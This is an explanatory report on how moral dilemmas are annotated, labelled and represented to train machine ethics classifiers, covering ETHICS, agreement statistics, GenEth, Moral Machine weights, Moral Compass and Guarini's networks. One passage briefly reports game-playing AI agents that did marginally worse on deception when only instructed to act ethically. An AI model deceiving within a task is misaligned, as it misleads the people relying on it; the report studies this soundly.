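# Annotating and representing moral dilemmas to train machine ethics classifiers

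## From a moral dilemma to a training example

Machine ethics tries to make computer systems act, or give advice, in morally acceptable ways. One of its tools is the classifier, a model that takes a description of a situation and assigns the action in it one of a fixed set of labels, such as "wrong" or "not wrong". *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 48 systems with some ethics built in. It distinguished top-down systems, whose designers translate moral knowledge into rules, from bottom-up systems, which learn from labelled examples. A classifier trained on people's judgments is bottom-up. According to the survey, the weak point of this approach is the data, because the machine may learn the wrong rules if the labels are inconsistent or leave out the properties that matter.

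Most projects follow roughly the same steps. Someone writes the situation as a scenario, the text that people will judge and the model will receive. The designers decide what annotators should mark, which is at least a verdict and sometimes also the norm at stake or the reason for the verdict. Several annotators, often paid crowd workers, then judge each scenario, and the designers combine their verdicts into one label. They train a model to predict the label from the scenario and test it on scenarios held out of training. Researchers disagree about almost all of these steps, and some critics think that no collection of labelled dilemmas can teach ethics.

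### An invented case, and a test for dilemmas

In a made-up example, Mara's friend misses a day of work to go to a job interview and asks her to tell his employer that he was ill.

A dataset might represent a dilemma about lying for a friend in two sentences: "My friend skipped work for a job interview. I told his boss he had been ill." Two of the writer's choices could each change an annotator's verdict. The word "skipped" suggests that the friend did something wrong, and the text omits whether the employer punishes employees who look for other jobs.

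A moral dilemma is a situation in which each available option breaks some moral duty or sacrifices something of moral value. Mara, for example, must either lie, as her friend asks, or let him down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the philosophers' definition, in which a person ought to do each of two actions and can do either one but not both. Its examples include Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who felt bound both to stay with his mother and to go and fight the Germans who had killed his brother.

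De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, turned this definition into a test that a computer can run. They had a language model extract 185 candidate dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, *Les Misérables* among them. The model wrote each one as a premise P, which states the facts, and two duties, D₁ and D₂, all in variables that are either true or false. A solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of constraints, then checked three conditions:

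- P and D₁ can hold together.
- P and D₂ can hold together.
- P, D₁ and D₂ cannot all hold together.

Of the 185 candidates, 156 passed.

In Mara's case, let L stand for "Mara tells the employer that her friend was ill". The premise is that he was not ill and has asked her to say he was. The duty of loyalty is "if he asks, then L", and the duty of honesty is "if he was not ill, then not L". The premise is consistent with loyalty alone, which makes L true, and with honesty alone, which makes L false. The case passes the test because the two duties together require L to be both true and false.

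But it passes only if the encoder is careful. If the premise also contains L, because Mara lies later in the story, honesty alone conflicts with the premise and the second condition fails. In a batch of 130 machine-written dilemmas, De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found 20 in which a single course of action could satisfy both duties and eight in which one duty was impossible from the start, mostly for this reason. The worked example in their extraction prompt has the same fault. A man steals bread for a starving child, and the premise already includes the theft, so the duty not to steal can never be satisfied.

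The wording of the duties matters just as much. If loyalty requires only that Mara not give her friend away, she can tell the employer that she would rather not discuss it. This satisfies both duties, so there is no dilemma. Whoever writes the encoding therefore decides how much loyalty requires, since the solver only checks what is encoded.

The test also doesn't cover which duty weighs more. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is no longer in his right mind. He ought to return it and he ought to prevent harm, but nearly everyone agrees that preventing harm comes first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as a conflict and not a genuine dilemma, because in a genuine dilemma neither duty overrides the other. Mara's case may well be a conflict of the same kind. Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory leaves no genuine dilemmas,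 and philosophers have challenged that assumption only in the last sixty years or so. The dispute matters to anyone building a dataset, because every dilemma has a correct label, however hard to find, if one duty always prevails, but where neither does, any single label leaves out something true about the case.

### Collecting verdicts and combining them

Much later work builds on ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI with Shared Human Values*. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the short everyday scenarios after passing a qualification test. Each wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does not. Other workers relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers discarded those with low agreement. The researchers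 took longer scenarios from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and 95% of the voters agreed.

Hendrycks and colleagues state that their examples are not ambiguous moral dilemmas. Mara's case would probably have been removed during the relabelling. A classifier trained on such data learns from cases that people find easy, and its designers can only hope that what it learns also applies to hard ones.

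Annotators also need instructions on how to read a scenario. Without them, one annotator may imagine a cruel employer and another a kind one, and they would be judging different situations. For *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 ETHICS items and had three people from a pool of five judge each one again. They told annotators to take the scenario as stated, assume ordinary circumstances, add no facts, and ignore law and etiquette unless these bore directly on the case.

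Researchers usually combine the annotators' verdicts into a majority label, which is the most common verdict. If three of five annotators call Mara's lie wrong, the label is "wrong", just as it would be if all five had agreed. The training data doesn't record the split, who the two dissenters were, or any reasons they had.

A less obvious problem, as *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out, is that majority labels can contradict one another even when each annotator judges consistently. Suppose that in a pool of five, two people condemn every lie told for a friend and three condemn none. A panel of three that includes both strict annotators will label Mara's lie wrong, while a panel of three with only one of them will label a nearly identical lie acceptable. The model is then trained on conflicting labels even though no annotator has changed their mind.

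*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) examined eight annotation tasks and found that in many of them a significant share of annotators had agreement scores of only 0 to 0.4 with the majority label. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of data annotation, goes further and calls majority voting a primary site of demographic discrimination. Its evidence for this comes largely from tasks such as detecting toxic language, so it is less certain how far the claim applies to judgments about everyday lies. Machidon and colleagues seem right to use the majority label only as a practical point of comparison and not as moral truth.

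### Measuring agreement

Designers usually report how often their annotators agreed. The raw percentage flatters them, since two people who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance alone would produce. Take two annotators who judge the same 100 scenarios:

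| | B: wrong | B: not wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A: wrong | 50 | 10 |
| A: not wrong | 20 | 20 |

They agree on 70 scenarios, so observed agreement is 0.70. A calls 60% of the scenarios wrong and B calls 70% wrong. If each labeled scenarios at random in those proportions, both would choose "wrong" with probability 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and "not wrong" with probability 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Chance agreement is therefore 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.16 / 0.46, or about 0.35.

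The correction for chance agreement has the largest effect when one verdict dominates. If each annotator labels 90 of the 100 scenarios "wrong", chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, so they could agree on 82 scenarios and still have a kappa of zero.

Machidon and colleagues report agreement of 0.881 among their annotators, with a Fleiss' kappa (which handles more than two annotators) of 0.755. The three strongest language models in the study matched the majority label about as often, on 88.3% to 88.9% of items, yet their kappas against it were 0.849 to 0.857. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 0.51 for the annotators and about 0.22 for the models, so the two sets of kappas are not comparable. The human kappa also comes from items that had already passed the agreement filter in ETHICS. It would probably be lower on real dilemmas, and one cannot tell from a low kappa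 alone whether the annotators were careless or the question was hard.

### Training and testing

The standard method is to fine-tune a language model that has already learned from a large body of text, which means adjusting its internal weights on labelled scenarios until its predictions fit the labels. Hendrycks and colleagues did this in 2020 with 13,910 scenarios of everyday morality. They kept back two test sets of nearly 4,000 scenarios each, one ordinary and one filtered to remove superficial cues that might give the answer away. RoBERTa-large, a strong model at the time, labelled 90.4% of the ordinary set correctly and 63.4% of the filtered set, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the drop arises because the filter is designed to make the test harder for models, but the ordinary score alone would still have overstated the model's ability.

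A label can also be a ranking. For the part of ETHICS on well-being, workers ranked pairs of scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. The model learned to give each scenario a number U, with the training loss −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)), where s₁ is the scenario that people preferred and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the preferred scenario scores well above the other and large when the order is reversed. Workers can use a ranking to record that one option is somewhat better without calling the other wrong, which would suit a case like Mara's. However, the trained model scored winning $100,000 slightly above winning $101,000.

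### What kind of claim a label makes

When a trained classifier labels a new scenario "wrong", the label can be read as a claim in descriptive ethics, about what people judge to be wrong, or in normative ethics, about what is wrong. A survey can settle a descriptive claim such as "Three of five annotators condemned Mara's lie." But counting annotators can't settle the normative claim that Mara's lie was wrong without a further argument for why their opinion should decide.

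Research in this field often moves from describing moral judgments to making them. In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) reviewed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 did not define their moral terms. They also found that several papers described their work as descriptive or applied ethics but then used their models to judge new situations. These include the papers on Delphi, a much-publicised system for judging everyday acts, and ETHICS. Hendrycks and colleagues present the everyday-morality task in ETHICS as a test of what should be, though its labels record what workers and Reddit voters thought.

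Western normative ethics has three main families of theory. Consequentialism judges an action by its results, so Mara's lie is acceptable if it does more good than the alternatives. Deontology judges an action by duties and rules, so the lie is wrong if she has a duty not to deceive in this case, whatever the results. Virtue ethics judges an action by the character it shows, so the question is what an honest and loyal person would do in her place.

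The choice of ethical theory affects what a scenario has to contain. A consequentialist annotator will want to know whether the employer finds out and who has to cover the missed shift. Many deontologists will ask what Mara intended. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that consequentialists largely disregard intentions. A two-sentence scenario is weak evidence for a virtue ethicist, because one act reveals little about character. Of the 92 papers that Vida and colleagues reviewed, 26 mention one of these three families of theory, while 49 build on moral foundations theory, a scheme from psychology that sorts moral concerns into kinds such as care, fairness and loyalty. It describes how people make moral judgments without defining what is right.

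### Uses, and the arrival of general models

In the review, researchers most often use models of this kind to predict which moral values a text expresses (24 papers), and in nine papers they build advisers that judge actions. Others have used a classifier to steer a second system. In *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) annotated every possible state of 25 text adventure games and gave the game-playing agents an "artificial conscience", a model that used everyday moral knowledge to assess their actions. The agents then behaved better without playing any worse.

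*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) discusses a similar conscience, trained on the everyday-morality part of ETHICS and used in a set of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games. The paper suggests that its results on deception reflect ETHICS not clearly labeling white lies and lies of omission as immoral. Mara's lie is close to these cases. The paper also covers a simpler method, instructing a language model to act ethically without a separate classifier. Agents given this instruction did better in every category except deception, where they did marginally worse.

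General language models now do much of the work in this pipeline. The models that Machidon and colleagues tested had no special training for the task. Like the human annotators, they received instructions and returned labels. Models now annotate as well. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) used the open model GPT-OSS-120B to produce 25,352 annotations of other models' moral reasoning, and used human annotations to check that the automated judgments picked up meaningful distinctions.

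## The view that experts should name the morally relevant features

One long-standing view is that ethics experts should first list the features that matter morally, such as harm, honesty and respect for a person's choices. Annotators or software then record how strongly each feature is present in a scenario, and the classifier learns only how the features combine into a verdict. Its input would be a few values, perhaps −2 for honesty and +1 for helping a friend, rather than the sentence "I told his boss he had been ill."

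Supporters give three main reasons. Designers can explain a verdict by pointing to the features that produced it. The machine needs fewer examples, because it doesn't have to learn that honesty matters and the friend's name doesn't. And if the features are abstract enough, the same list can be used for dilemmas involving hospitals, cars and everyday favours.

The view also depends on experts agreeing. In *GenEth* (2014), the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson maintain that ethicists agree on the relevant features and the right action in many particular cases, and that machines should not decide the cases on which ethicists disagree.

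### Learning a principle from a few judged cases

GenEth is a program that asks an ethicist about particular cases and works out a general principle from the answers. It represents them as follows:

- A feature is a whole number, positive if the feature is present in an action and negative if it is absent.
- Each feature gives rise to a duty, either to maximise it (respect for autonomy) or to minimise it (harm).
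- An action is a list of numbers that show how far it satisfies or violates each duty.
- A case compares two actions. The program subtracts the values of the worse action from those of the better one.
- A principle is a set of clauses, each of which sets a minimum for the differences. One action is preferable to another if the differences meet every minimum in at least one clause.

The main example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object ahead. The actions are scored on preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy, in that order. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers to leave the driver alone, so the case is represented by the second set of scores minus the first, (0, 0, 2). GenEth also generates the reverse, (0,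 0, −2), as an example that the principle must reject.

GenEth learns by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. It starts with a rule that accepts everything, requiring only that each difference be at least −2. It then raises these minimums until the rule rejects the reversed case. Here, requiring an autonomy difference of at least −1 is enough.

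In the second case the driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the ethicist wants the car to take over. The case is (0, 2, −2), which the first rule rejects because of the −2 for autonomy. GenEth therefore tightens that rule and adds a second clause:

(lane ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ −1) or (lane ≥ 1)

Four more cases bring in speeding and harm to people. In one, the driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital, and in another the driver hasn't braked for a person in the road. One of the final principle's five clauses favours the action that better keeps to the speed limit, but only if that action is not much worse at preventing harm. This condition is how the program learned to let the driver speed to the hospital.

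The ethicist does not need a complete list of features at the start. *GENETH* (Anderson and Anderson, 2013), an earlier account of the program, describes a dialogue about a system that reminds patients to take medication and must decide whether to notify someone when a patient refuses. The ethicist says to notify if the patient will come to harm, but not to if the patient will only miss a small benefit. GenEth then suggests a duty to minimise benefit. The ethicist rejects it and, when prompted for a feature that counts in favour of not notifying, names respect for autonomy. In the next case, the patient would miss a large benefit, and the ethicist says to notify. Because the program has so far recorded benefit only as present or absent, this case has the same values as the previous one but the opposite verdict. The ethicist resolves the contradiction by allowing benefit to take the values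 2 and −2.

If two ethicists disagreed about Mara's lie, the same check with GenEth could show whether they had named different features, assigned different degrees or weighed the duties differently.

Anderson and Anderson tested principles from four domains in what they call an Ethical Turing Test. Five ethicists each answered 28 multiple-choice questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched GenEth's. However, about 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with GenEth every time. The other four matched it on 95 of 112 answers (85%). On every question, a majority of the five agreed with GenEth. This is decent evidence that a handful of cases can capture what ethicists think in a narrow domain, though the test would have been harder if none of the ethicists had helped to set the questions.

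Learning from only six cases also leaves gaps in the driving principle. Suppose the car can avoid a pedestrian only by leaving its lane. Staying is preferable under one clause because it keeps the car better in its lane, but swerving is preferable under another because it better prevents harm. GenEth treats two actions as equally good when each is preferable to the other, so it would rate hitting the pedestrian and swerving as equally good. Anderson and Anderson call verdicts on untested cases provisional, and adding one more case would fix this fault, but somebody has to think of that case first. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (2018) later applied the approach to a robot that cares for elderly people.

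### Finding features that work in every domain

GenEth uses a general format, but the ethicist names a new set of features for each domain, and each domain gets its own principle. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) sought a more general approach. They pointed out that a better planning algorithm can be used immediately in any domain, while systems that make moral decisions seemed to need new rules each time. They proposed two general ways to represent a dilemma.

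The first comes from game theory. A game tree has a branch for each choice, and each path ends in the pay-offs for everyone involved. In the trust game, player 1 has $100 and may give up $50, which the experimenter triples and passes to player 2. Player 2 can then return some of the $150 or keep it all. Most people would think it wrong to return nothing, partly because player 1 took a risk by trusting player 2. Pay-offs alone can't express this, so Conitzer and colleagues want the analysis to take earlier moves into account.

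A tree can also leave out a distinction that philosophers consider important. Suppose a runaway train will kill one person unless somebody diverts it, in which case it will kill another. The tree for this case is symmetrical, so it can't distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Conitzer and colleagues suggest marking one action at each decision point as the "passive" one. This repair is simple, but any fixed format will need another extension whenever someone points out a morally relevant difference that it can't record. The same paper mentions what each person deserves as another feature that might need to be added.

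Their second proposal is closer to a classifier. Researchers would describe each dilemma as a list of feature values, ask people to judge it, and train a model on the results. For allocating a kidney, obvious features include how urgently a patient needs it and how likely their body is to reject it. But people could disagree about other features, such as whether a patient has donated a large sum to medical research. For a general system, Conitzer and colleagues look for abstract features in moral psychology, including moral foundations theory, and in philosophers' lists of morally relevant facts.

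They also want the trained classifier to be interpretable, because in ethics people expect reasons as well as right answers. Slides for the paper by Conitzer and colleagues give a toy example of eight cases, described by features such as address, criminal record and income. A decision tree sorts them correctly with three questions, but anyone who reads the tree can see that it treats income oddly. A person with an address and no criminal record gets a "no" if they have no income, while a person without an address gets a "yes" regardless of income. The eight examples happened not to include the case that would have prevented this. The fault would be much harder to find in a less readable model.

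In 2017, Conitzer and colleagues also used features because the language technology of the time could not handle dilemmas written as ordinary text. *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a survey, likewise treated designing a general representation as the main challenge for machine learning in this area. Current language models read everyday scenarios well enough to match most human verdicts, so the case for named features now depends on explanation and control instead.

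### Learning what each feature weighs

Even if experts name the features, they don't have to say how much each one counts. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, learned the weights from responses to the Moral Machine, a website on which people choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, report that the site collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories.

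The site has twenty characters, among them a female doctor and an old man. Learning a separate value for each would ignore what they have in common, so Kim and colleagues broke them down into abstract features such as "female", "old" and "doctor". A table of ones and zeros, with 18 rows and 24 columns, shows which features belong to each character and to circumstances such as crossing on a red light. Saving three old people puts a 3 in the "old" position, whatever their other features.

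The model multiplies each feature count by a weight and adds up the results to give the utility u of each outcome. The probability that a person chooses to swerve is then

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u₁ − u₀))

where u₁ is the utility of swerving and u₀ the utility of staying on course. Suppose that someone gives "young" a weight of 1.5 and "old" a weight of 0.5. If swerving saves one child and staying on course saves two old people, the utilities are 1.5 and 1.0, and the model predicts a 62% chance that this person swerves.

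Kim and colleagues give each person their own weights, but assume that these vary around an average for the group, such as a country. The model can therefore make reasonable predictions about someone from very few answers. In the main test, they trained it on eight answers from each person and predicted that person's other five, using samples of 4 to 128 people. They compared their model with three simpler ones. Replacing characters with abstract features improved the predictions, as did allowing for individual differences and using group data to help predict each member's answers. They show the gains only in a graph, so the size of the benefit from abstraction is hard to state.

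The model also gave some indication of which cases people find difficult. Among 1,727 US respondents, people took longer over the choices that the model predicted with the least certainty. A classifier with learned weights could therefore flag close calls, which a label alone does not show.

The weights describe what people chose on a website that made them pick one group or the other, and learning the weights from data doesn't correct for how that format shaped their choices. A person who thinks that gender should make no difference has no direct way to say so when the only choice is between a man and a woman. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies with a revised design and concluded that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally came from the trolley-style format.

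There is also a dispute about whether weights are enough. Anderson and Anderson write that they had earlier proved that linear weights on duties cannot capture the way duties interact, one reason GenEth uses clauses. Linear weights are enough for the driving cases, however. A weight of 3 for preventing harm, 2 for staying in lane and 1 for each of the other three duties gives the ethicist's answer in all six, and also favours swerving to avoid the pedestrian. The general worry is still serious, because in a weighted sum every duty trades against every other at a fixed rate, so enough small advantages will outweigh any harm. Someone who believes a duty gives way only above some threshold, or only in certain circumstances, needs a rule that can express a condition.

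### Filling in the features with a language model

An ethicist can set the values for six driving cases by hand but not for thousands of everyday ones. In *Moral Compass*, Aijaz, Batra and colleagues (2025) used language models to set the values instead. They collected posts from 28 Reddit forums in which people described a situation and were unsure whether they had acted rightly, then removed unsuitable posts by hand, which left 13,576 cases. These cases are meant to be ambiguous, unlike the clear-cut examples in ETHICS.

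The researchers worked with ethicists to choose a fixed set of features. For each post, a language model writes a short summary and names the action, the domain, the person who acts and the people affected. It describes the consequence and rates it for severity, duration and whether it was good or bad. It also records whether the intention was good, which ethical principles the action upheld and which it violated. Finally, it gives a verdict of morally right, wrong or grey. Five of the features also receive numerical scores between −1 and 1.

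Experts chose the features, but a language model supplied both their values and the labels. A classifier trained on those labels would learn to reproduce the language model's verdicts, including any biases in them.

To check the annotations, Aijaz and colleagues first compared five language models on a sample. Llama-3.3-70B was best at extracting features, while Qwen2.5-7B came closest to human scores, with an average error of 0.2. Eight ethicists then rated the output for 32 cases, about one in 400, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers say the ethicists agreed relatively well with the model, but the paper gives no average rating. The researchers also compared the model's verdicts with the top comments on 1,000 Reddit posts and found that users mostly agreed with the model. This check is larger but tests only the verdicts, and a model could reach the popular verdict while recording the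 wrong intention.

The researchers also turned the dataset into a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items. A case might be linked to its domain, the principle it violates and a severity score. Their sample query retrieves every case with a severity score between −0.5 and 0. Someone studying Mara's situation could ask for all cases in which a person with good intentions violated honesty and compare the verdicts. This is an advantage of named features, since a search for similar wording would miss many of these cases.

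### Working out a score for Mara's lie

Moral Compass also includes a formula that turns the features into a verdict. It combines a score for consequences (C), one for principles (P) and one for intention (I), each with a weight that the user can set to suit a theory or a domain:

E = w_C·C + w_P·P + w_I·I

A positive E counts towards "right" and a negative E towards "wrong". Between them lies a grey area, from −t to +t, whose width depends on the case:

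t = d + s

Here d is a default for the domain, which ethicists have checked for 17 domains, and s is the standard deviation of the three weighted terms. The published results can be reproduced only by ignoring the signs of the terms when calculating s.

Aijaz and colleagues try the formula on trolley problems, with d set at 0.2 for medical ethics. When a trolley will kill either five people or one, letting the five die scores −0.59, which is wrong, and sacrificing the one scores −0.23, which is grey. In a second version, a doctor can save either a close friend or a sworn enemy. Saving the friend scores −0.26, which is grey, and saving the enemy scores −0.64, which is wrong, mainly because the intention scores −0.8. It is hard to see why it would be wrong for a doctor to save an enemy, especially if the doctor has taken the Hippocratic oath. Readers can easily trace the verdict to the intention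 score, but the formula includes no justification for that score.

For Mara, suppose that the consequences are mildly good (0.4) because her friend keeps his job, that she violates honesty (−0.8), and that she means well (0.8). These values are invented, and d is again 0.2. The table shows the results under four ways of setting up the case.

| Set-up | Consequences | Principles | Intention | E | t | Verdict |
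|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 0.3 each | 0.12 | −0.24 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.27 | grey |
| The same, with loyalty also counted | 0.12 | −0.03 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.31 | right |
| 0.8 on principles, 0.1 on the others | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.08 | −0.52 | 0.54 | grey |
| 0.8 on intention, 0.1 on the others | 0.04 | −0.08 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.54 | right |

In the second row, the annotator has noticed that Mara also upholds loyalty. If loyalty scores 0.6, its average with honesty is −0.1, and the verdict changes from grey to right. But lowering the intention score by 0.2, from 0.8 to 0.6, would make the case grey again, and 0.2 is the average error of the best model that Aijaz and colleagues tested.

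The third row is more surprising, because a user who puts most of the weight on principles and regards the lie as a serious violation of one still can't get the verdict "wrong". The single large term increases the standard deviation, which widens the grey area. This also happens in more extreme cases. With equal weights of one third, an action with the worst possible consequences (−1) and zeros elsewhere scores −0.33 against a threshold of 0.39, so it is grey. An action that is mildly bad in all three respects (−0.3 each) scores only −0.30, but its threshold stays at 0.2, so it counts as wrong. Aijaz and colleagues intended extreme values to widen the grey area, to reflect how much the considerations differ, but this makes an action that is terrible in one respect the hardest to condemn.

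### Matching features to ethical theories

Moral Compass presents its three scores as the three main families of ethical theory. Consequences stand for consequentialism, intention for deontology, and principles for virtue ethics. The first pairing is uncontroversial, but many philosophers would object to the other two. Deontology is most obviously concerned with whether an act violates a principle such as honesty, and a virtue ethicist usually learns more about character from a person's intention than from a list of principles. The importance Kant gave to a good will offers some support for pairing intention with deontology, although he did not think that a kind motive excused a lie.

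The labels matter because users set a weight for each theory. Someone who wants a strongly deontological verdict on Mara's lie would raise the weight for deontology, which in Moral Compass is the weight on intention. The lie then comes out as morally right, as the last row of the table shows. Nearly every deontologist would expect giving more weight to duty to have the opposite effect.

The same research group has matched features to ethical theories differently elsewhere. In *ApplE*, Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2025) treat intention as a sign of virtue and link deontology to the rules an action follows. ApplE is an ontology, a formal vocabulary of concepts and their relations that lets software draw conclusions by logic. One part covers ethical theories, principles and domains, and the other covers the context of an event, including who acted, what they intended and what happened.

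The main example is a doctor who prescribes thirty tablets of OxyContin, a powerful opioid, to a teenager after dental surgery. The doctor means well but doesn't fully know how addictive the drug is, and prescribes more than policy allows. The drug relieves the pain, and the patient becomes addicted. A rule multiplies the scores for the severity, duration and goodness of a consequence, adds the scores for intention and for the principles upheld and violated, and classifies the action as morally wrong if the total is below zero. As written, the rule evaluates one consequence at a time and doesn't weigh the pain relief against the addiction, so it classifies the action as wrong if any one consequence is bad enough.

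Aijaz and colleagues prefer logical inference to pure learning because learned models can treat nearly identical cases differently and nobody can say why. With an ontology, a user can trace the verdict to the facts that led to it. They admit that their rules are too rigid for hard cases, because an action counts as grey only if its good and bad aspects balance exactly and the intention is neutral. For such cases they suggest combining the ontology with a learning model.

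In their latest work, *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026) train the classifier to identify which ethical theory best explains a case, rather than to give a verdict. They divide the three families of theory into 15 subcategories, such as act utilitarianism, rights-based deontology and the ethics of care, and use 30 cases for each, 450 in all. Most cases come from the Moral Compass data, and the researchers used a language model to write more where they could not find enough. They assign intention to virtue ethics and principles to deontology, the reverse of Moral Compass.

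For each case, the classifier receives the text as a learned vector, the named context features, and three scores from the language model DeepSeek V3 for how well the case fits each family of theory. It picks the right subcategory 88.9% of the time. Accuracy falls to 85.6% without the theory scores, 81.1% without the context features, and 77.8% with the text alone. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that named features add something to what a model can learn from text, but it is weak. The percentages fit a test set of 90 cases, which would mean the full system got only ten more cases right than text alone. The features and scores also came from language models that had processed the same text, so some of the gain may come simply from having other models interpret it.

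A label such as "ethics of care" could still help Mara see what kind of reason supports the lie, but not whether that reason is good enough.

### Naming the features after people have judged

In most of these projects, the features are chosen before anyone judges the cases, and in GenEth an ethicist names them while judging. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) collected all the judgments first and looked for features afterwards. They wrote 300 scenarios about six kinds of action, including lying to offer emotional support and lying out of self-interest. In a survey, 101 people each judged 50 scenarios, saying whether they would blame the person in each one, support them or remain neutral.

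Their system groups the scenarios for each action by how the answers were distributed. For example, cases of lying that most people supported go into one group, and cases that divided people go into another. A language model then looks for concise yes-or-no features that the scenarios in one group share and those in other groups lack, such as whether a patient gave explicit consent to euthanasia. The system learns a weight for each feature and uses these weights to assign a scenario to a group and predict the most common answer.

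The predictions matched the majority in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% when the researchers asked the same language models directly for a verdict. The doubling is less impressive given that random guessing among three possible answers would be right about a third of the time. The models were also fairly small, and the score for one of them ranged from 0.41 to 0.64 depending on the wording of the prompt, so a better prompt might have closed much of the gap. The system's weights are a stronger result. They show which circumstances go with blame or support, and they come from people's answers rather than from an expert's theory.

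This approach gives up some of the control that the original view promised. No ethics expert has to approve the features, and the language model can get them wrong. In the paper's worked example, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn late at night. The system records "Armed attacker" as one of the features, although the scenario doesn't mention a weapon or an attack. It still assigns the scenario to the right group, in which most people support the farmer. Anyone can spot the mistake by reading the features, but nobody would suspect it from the correct prediction, and few people will check the features of thousands of scenarios. Some networks that learn from text alone form features much like those that experts would name, which raises the question of whether anyone needs to name them in advance.

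## The view that a network should learn the features from labelled text

Many machine learning researchers would omit the list of features. They give a network the text of each scenario and the verdict that people reached, and training determines which properties of the text affect the output. For Mara's lie, the network would receive "I told his boss he had been ill" and a label, without a score of −2 for honesty. Dishonesty would affect its verdicts only if detecting it helped the network predict the labels.

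One argument for this view is that no list of features is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that it is usually fine to take a penny lying in the street but not to take cash from a wallet lying there. A designer could add a feature for whether the owner is likely to come back, but the next scenario would depend on something else, such as how close a baby is to a fire. Most of these facts are ordinary knowledge about the world that an ethicist wouldn't think to list.

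The importance of a feature also depends on context. Most people think it is wrong to kill a bear, acceptable to kill a bear to save a child, and wrong to kill a bear to please a child. These examples come from work on Delphi, the system for judging everyday acts. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues argue in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025) that AI systems apply abstract rules badly when the rules conflict. For instance, lying to protect a loved one's feelings breaks a rule against lying but follows a rule against hurting people. Jiang and colleagues compare hand-written moral rules with the rule-based AI of earlier decades, which could not handle the variety of real situations.

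Jiang and colleagues also argue that researchers make fewer moral decisions of their own when they collect many people's verdicts on simple, familiar situations than when they write rules. Writing rules requires them to decide which principles deserve consideration. Jiang and colleagues accept that they still made some value-laden choices, so the strength of the argument depends on how many such choices remain in an actual dataset.

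### Guarini's networks and the dispute over principles

The earliest networks of this kind came out of a dispute in philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* defines particularism as the view that whether an action is right depends on how the relevant features combine in the particular context, not on moral principles. Particularists point out that principles commonly have exceptions, which often have exceptions too. Generalists think that moral reasoning needs principles. Critics asked Jonathan Dancy, one of the best-known particularists, how anyone could learn right from wrong without principles, and he suggested that artificial neural networks might show how.

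Between 2005 and 2013, Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor, built several small networks to test this suggestion. One of the first learned from 22 cases. In some, Jack kills Jill and saves innocent lives, which was labelled permissible. In others, he kills her and makes a lot of money, which was labelled impermissible. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, reports that the network then classified 38 further cases fairly well. But its verdicts could depend on whether the killer was Jack or Jill, unless both did exactly the same things in the training cases. It also could not give reasons for its verdicts.

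Guarini (2013), in *Case Classification, Similarities, Spaces of Reasons, and Coherences*, describes a larger version called the Moral Case Classifier. In every case, Jack or Jill either kills the other or allows the other to die. Most cases add one or more motives, from a set of six, or consequences, from a set of eight. The network takes in a case one phrase at a time:

- Eight input units receive a numerical code for the phrase, such as "Jill" or "kills".
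- Twenty-four hidden units combine this code with what the network has kept from earlier phrases.
- Twenty-four context units store a copy of the hidden units' values, as a memory for when the next phrase arrives.
- One output unit gives the verdict. The target is 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible.

Guarini trained the network to give a verdict on each part of a case as it arrived, as well as on the whole. Training was always faster this way than with a target only at the end, and some networks did not learn any other way.

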